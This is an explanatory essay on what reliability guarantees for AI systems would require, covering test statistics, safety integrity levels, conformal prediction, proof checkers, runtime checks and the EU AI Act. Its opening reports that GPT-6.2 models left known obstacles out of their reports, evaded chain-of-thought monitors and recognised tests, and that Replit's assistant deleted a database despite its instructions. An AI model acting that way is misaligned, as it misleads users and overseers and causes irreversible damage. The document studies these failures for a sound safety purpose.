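OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. The company had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Honest reporting is still a problem. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the main findings of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they act as people intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A user who is told that the work is finished, but not that a data source was unavailable, may not think to check the result.

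GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. thezvi argues that test results become more misleading as models get better at recognising tests, so unchanged scores mean that safety is getting worse. The scores alone don't establish this, but if a model behaves differently when tested, its measured error rate would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

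OpenAI's suggested prompts for GPT-6.2 Astra give the model more freedom when its actions can be undone. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, they tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop and ask if the task's scope changes substantially, if it is blocked or if the user has a decision to make, and it should check in before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

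This fits the cost rule well, since approval is worth most when R is close to L. However, a prompt relies on the model to judge which actions are irreversible and then to comply, and Replit's assistant deleted the database despite its instructions. Developers can instead have ordinary software withhold permission for such actions until a person grants it. An agent without the password to the live database can't delete it by mistake, unless it finds another way in.

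## What would a reliability guarantee require?

Withholding a password can stop an agent from deleting a database, but most guarantees users want are harder to make. For example, a firm that uses a model to process invoices wants the totals to be right.

### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a supplier promises that its system will enter a wrong total on no more than 1 in 1,000 typed English invoices of up to three pages. The supplier claims this with 95% confidence, for the current model, prompt and mix of invoices. The promise has five parts.

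| Part | In this promise | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Typed English invoices of up to three pages | A clerk can't tell whether the promise covers a handwritten invoice |
| Definition of failure | A wrong total | The supplier can count the right number in the wrong currency as a success |
| Permitted rate | One in 1,000 | Nobody can say whether three errors in a month break the promise |
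| Confidence | 95% | The supplier can base the claim on ten lucky trials |
| Conditions | Same model, prompt and mix of invoices | The supplier keeps making the claim after changing the model |

The supplier should also state how many invoices the system will process, because a system that declines every invoice never enters a wrong total.

The permitted rate is the limit on how often the system may fail, and the confidence is how strong the evidence is for that limit. By the 3/n bound, processing 3,000 invoices without an error supports a limit of one failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the same result supports a limit of only about one in 650.

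A test result applies only to the conditions tested. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that a claim based on failure-free use holds only for the same software version, on the same hardware, used in the same way. They cite the Ariane 5 rocket accident, in which a small change in use from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on how the software behaved. For a language model, the conditions also include the prompt, since rewording a request changed several of the multiplication horizons that Sato measured. They also include the operating distribution, which is the mix of tasks the system is given in use. For example, an error rate measured on earlier invoices may no longer apply if a new supplier's invoices show one total before tax and another after it.

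### How far can testing go?

Aviation engineers faced the limits of testing long before anyone used language models. Critical systems in airliners often have to meet a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that this target isn't extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the 3/n bound, showing that a system meets the target takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

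Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but not enough to make very low failure rates practical to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

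Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend to the flight target and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take hundreds of thousands of years to find. Common faults tend to appear early, leaving rare ones that can stay hidden for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A developer who patches a prompt after every mistake can expect similarly diminishing returns.

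Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time, the test becomes feasible. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years.

Language models are closer to this exception than flight controls are. The once-a-day system needs about 400 million test questions, and 1,000 copies of a model that takes a minute per question could answer them in under ten months. It is harder to find 400 million different questions that resemble real use and have trustworthy answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheaper computers have made very long tests possible, so doubts about the test oracle (whatever decides if an output is correct) now matter more.

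A clean run is also a weak basis for predicting the future. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini model an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that the system lasts another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and only about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Evidence from earlier products can raise these odds, but usually not by much. If a development method has met its reliability target n times out of n, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last five models all met a reliability target would therefore have about an 86% chance of meeting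 it with the sixth. Littlewood and Strigini think such estimates are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that affect its reliability.

### How engineering standards set the rate

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A system in demand mode, such as an emergency shutdown valve, acts only when something else goes wrong, while one in continuous mode controls a process all the time. The table takes its demand-mode bands from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and its other figures from the standard, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them. The failure-free history is the amount needed for 95% confidence.

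| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
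| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

(The history is long enough to show the strictest rate in each band. Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4 as requiring a failure probability below one in 100,000, which is the strict end of the demand-mode band.)

An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks fails twice as often as even SIL 1 allows. Meyerson and colleagues' voting system, by contrast, made more than enough correct moves in a row for SIL 4 in demand mode. But a safety inspector would give that count little weight, because every move came from the same puzzle.

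Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around software so that nobody has to depend on the software being extremely reliable. In 1993, British nuclear guidelines never credited safety-critical software with a rate better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini added in 2011 that they had never meant to propose a fixed limit for all software, since the kinds of evidence available for a few lines of code are very different from those available for an air traffic control network.

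### Does a failure rate make sense for software?

Daniels and Tudor reject these statistics for software altogether. The formulas assume that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, which isn't always true. In one of their examples, a program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fail the next day. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, also doesn't allow safety assessors to treat software like hardware with a known failure rate.

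Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty is real whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They consider it a benefit of the method if the calculation shows that engineers have little reason for confidence in a system. Their view seems the better one for reasoning models, whose answers to a single question can vary at random. Still, the leap-day problem has an equivalent for agents, since a test of short conversations wouldn't reveal an error that appears only after weeks of accumulated notes.

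Another way to avoid a very long test is to combine parts that testers can measure separately. If two models each make an error on one task in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one task in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that programming teams working independently tend to make mistakes on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of tasks are hard, each model independently fails on 10% of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each model still has an error rate of one in 1,000, but both are wrong on one task in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their errors were independent across all tasks.

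### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction assumes a model will make errors and calculates how conservative its outputs must be to keep the error rate below a target. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

For example, developers might set a target error rate of 1% for a model that answers multiple-choice questions, and have 999 calibration questions, which have known answers and weren't used in training.

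1. For each calibration question, subtract the probability that the model gives the right answer from 1. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the score is 0.1.
2. Sort the 999 scores from lowest to highest and take the 990th as the threshold, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. Say this score is 0.97.
3. For each new question, keep every option whose score is 0.97 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 3%.

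The result is a set of options that contains the right answer at least 99% of the time. If only one option remains, the user might accept it, and if three remain, a person can choose among them.

The method relies on the questions being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, and in 990 of them it is no higher than the threshold. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) explains that, if no scores tie, the true probability is also at most 1/(n + 1) above the target, so here it lies between 99% and 99.1%.

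This argument holds even for a poor model, which will produce larger sets. But a target of one error in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration questions. The 1% error rate is an average over many possible calibration samples. With a single sample of 999, the long-run error rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

### What the average can hide

Suppose 5% of a firm's invoices are in a foreign currency, and the system gets 20% of those wrong and all the others right. Its overall error rate is 1%, so a conformal guarantee of at most 1% error would hold despite the much higher error rate on foreign-currency invoices.

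Users would prefer a guarantee about the particular invoice in front of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that exact guarantees of this kind are impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. A partial remedy, covered in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is to calibrate a separate threshold for each known group. At a 1% target, each group needs at least 99 calibration examples. Someone also has to think of the groups in advance, so this doesn't help with surprises such as the fraction 2/7.

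The guarantee no longer holds if new cases stop being exchangeable with the calibration cases. This could happen when a firm starts buying from another country, or when staff notice that the system handles easy invoices well and start sending it only the hard ones.

### Applying conformal methods to written answers

A written answer has no short list of options to keep or discard. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) that filters individual claims instead. It splits the answer into separate claims, gives each one a risk score, and removes those that score above a threshold. The threshold is calibrated so that all the remaining claims are correct in at least a chosen share of answers.

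Removing individual claims works for a biography, but it can ruin an argument. If the software deletes the second of three steps, the third may be true and still have no support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes coherent factuality, a method developed by Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) that keeps a step only along with the steps it depends on. The method assumes that these dependencies are known, but in practice they may not be.

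A loose definition of a correct claim can also weaken the guarantee. Some methods count an answer as correct if the reference text supports it, and *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that incomplete or misleading answers can pass. For example, if a patient asks how much of a drug to take, "less than a kilogram" is true but doesn't tell them the dose.

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, apply the idea to reasoning models by letting them abstain. Each model wrote 16 chains of thought per question. The system gave each chain a vote, with more weight for chains that scored higher on a measure of quality, and answered only if the winning answer's share of the votes was above a threshold. For n calibration questions and a target error rate α, they chose the lowest threshold at which the share of questions answered wrongly was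 at most

α − (1 − α)/n.

With 999 questions and a target of 1%, this formula allows nine wrong answers. The small correction allows for the next question being a tenth error, which would bring the total to 10 in 1,000, or exactly 1%.

Their experiments used 200 calibration questions and looser targets. The table shows average results at a target of 5%.

| Questions and model | Accuracy of a plain majority vote | Share answered | Accuracy on answered questions | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
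|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 45% | 90.2% | 4.6% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.3% | 63% | 92.3% | 4.9% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-14B | 88.0% | 77% | 93.5% | 5.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.3% | 80% | 94.9% | 4.2% |
| Grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-14B | 89.2% | 86% | 94.6% | 4.8% |

On average, the method met its guarantee in every row. But the 5% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. On the hardest questions, nearly 10% of the answers it gave were wrong. A limit on errors among only the answers given would be more useful to someone who acts on every answer, and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims for that.

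These targets are also far above one error in 1,000. Gu and colleagues tried targets as low as 2% with Qwen3-14B, but on competition mathematics, grading problems limited how low the measured error rate could go. When most of the chains make the same mistake, the winning share is high, so the system gives the wrong answer instead of declining. The threshold still limits such errors on average, but only by making the system decline many questions it would have got right.

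### Checking the answer instead of the model

A different kind of guarantee applies to each output and doesn't require a more reliable model. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A person or a model writes the claim in a formal language, such as Lean, and the model supplies the proof, which is checked without using the chain of thought.

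Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistake about the school buses makes a good example. The buses have six seats each and have to carry 4,422 students. The smallest sufficient number of buses, b, must satisfy

6b ≥ 4,422 and 6(b − 1) < 4,422.

Suppose the model wrongly rounds 737 up to 738 and tries to prove that 738 is the answer. It can prove that 738 buses have enough seats, since 6 × 738 = 4,428. But it also has to prove that 737 buses don't, which is false because 6 × 737 is exactly the 4,422 seats needed. No valid proof exists, so the checker rejects anything the model writes. If the model then submits 737, the checker confirms that 737 buses have enough seats and that 736 don't, since 6 × 736 = 4,416, and accepts the answer. The accepted answer is right even if the reasoning that led the model to it was nonsense.

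Proofs can also cover infinitely many cases, such as every possible input to a program. A program with such a proof is called verified code. An exact solver takes a formal list of rules and finds the answers itself. Runtime checks are simpler. They use ordinary software to inspect each action before it takes effect and block any that breaks a rule, such as a refund above a $100 limit.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no examples yet. Engineers have since verified much larger programs, including the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel.

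The checker itself can contain bugs, so designers try to keep the part that everyone has to trust small. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. If the model looks for shortcuts, the user also has to check that it hasn't changed the claim or added a convenient assumption. And a checker can't make the model find a proof, so the user may get no answer.

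### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

If the person who wrote the bus problem in formal language had left out the second half and asked only for 6b ≥ 4,422, the checker would accept a correct proof that 738 buses are enough, or that 5,000 are. Similarly, a sorting program might come with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies that claim, because the claim doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

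A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world. For example, a proof that there are enough buses may leave out teachers who also need seats. Littlewood and Strigini consider this mismatch a more fundamental problem than mistakes in proofs.

Two of the 2026 experiments described earlier don't close this gap. The translations into an engineering language all satisfied the language's rules, but a description of the wrong machine can also satisfy them. On the hard problems in *HyperLogic*, an exact solver couldn't correct a rule that the model had mistranslated.

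A runtime check could have caught many of Claude Opus 5's errors on Yang and Wang's engineering problems. When the model's code printed a limit below the stated load or speed, ordinary software could have compared the two numbers and rejected the answer.

The best protection is to check the formal statement as carefully as an ordinary user would check an answer. The statement is often much shorter than the proof, so a person can read it and try it on cases with known answers. In the bus example, 737 should pass, and 736 and 738 should fail. Having two models write the statement separately, as in *HyperLogic*, can reveal misreadings that the two don't share.

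### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets reliability duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lives. Providers must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans.

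These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Article 15 sets no maximum error rate, unlike IEC 61508. That is reasonable for a law that covers both exam marking and machinery, but it leaves most of the difficult decisions to providers and to the bodies that write technical standards. The duty to publish an accuracy figure is useful, but a buyer can't tell from a figure such as 99% whether the errors fall on a recognisable kind of task. IEC 61508 recommends stricter working practices at higher levels, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that its users still hadn't agreed on what following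 those practices shows about a system's reliability.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on a random sample | An upper limit on the error rate, at a stated confidence | Independent tasks from the same mix as in use, and a correct answer key | About 3,000 tasks to show one error in 1,000, repeated after each change | Very rare errors, and new kinds of task |
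| Testing every instance | No errors within a fixed range | Fixed prompt and reproducible decoding | One run per instance | Ranges too large to test, and other prompts |
| Conformal prediction | An average error rate below a target | New cases exchangeable with the calibration cases | Calibration data, and declined or vague answers | Errors concentrated in one group, and changes in use |
| Proof checkers and verified code | Every accepted output satisfies the formal statement | A correct checker and a statement that matches the intention | Writing the statement and finding a proof | Wrong or incomplete statements, and tasks nobody can formalise |
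| Exact solvers | A correct answer to the problem as written | A correct solver and correct translation | Translation, and sometimes very long computing times | Mistranslated rules |
| Runtime checks | No action that breaks a specified rule gets through | Every action passes through the check | Writing and maintaining the rules | Harmful actions that break no rule |

(Voting on each step can lower an error rate a great deal, but somebody still has to show how low it is.)

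*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, argues that neither formal verification nor conformal prediction is simply stronger than the other. Verification's guarantee holds for every case within an explicit model, while conformal prediction's holds on average, under assumptions about the data. The survey suggests using verification wherever someone can write a specification and conformal methods elsewhere, and stating which parts of the system each covers.

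In the invoice system, a model could read the amounts, and an ordinary program could add them up. A conformal threshold would send doubtful readings to a clerk, and a runtime check would block payments above a set limit or to a new bank account. The firm would then test the whole system on a fresh sample of invoices, and test it again whenever the supplier changed the model. The program would add correctly, but the total would still be wrong if the model read an 8 as a 3 and that reading passed the threshold.
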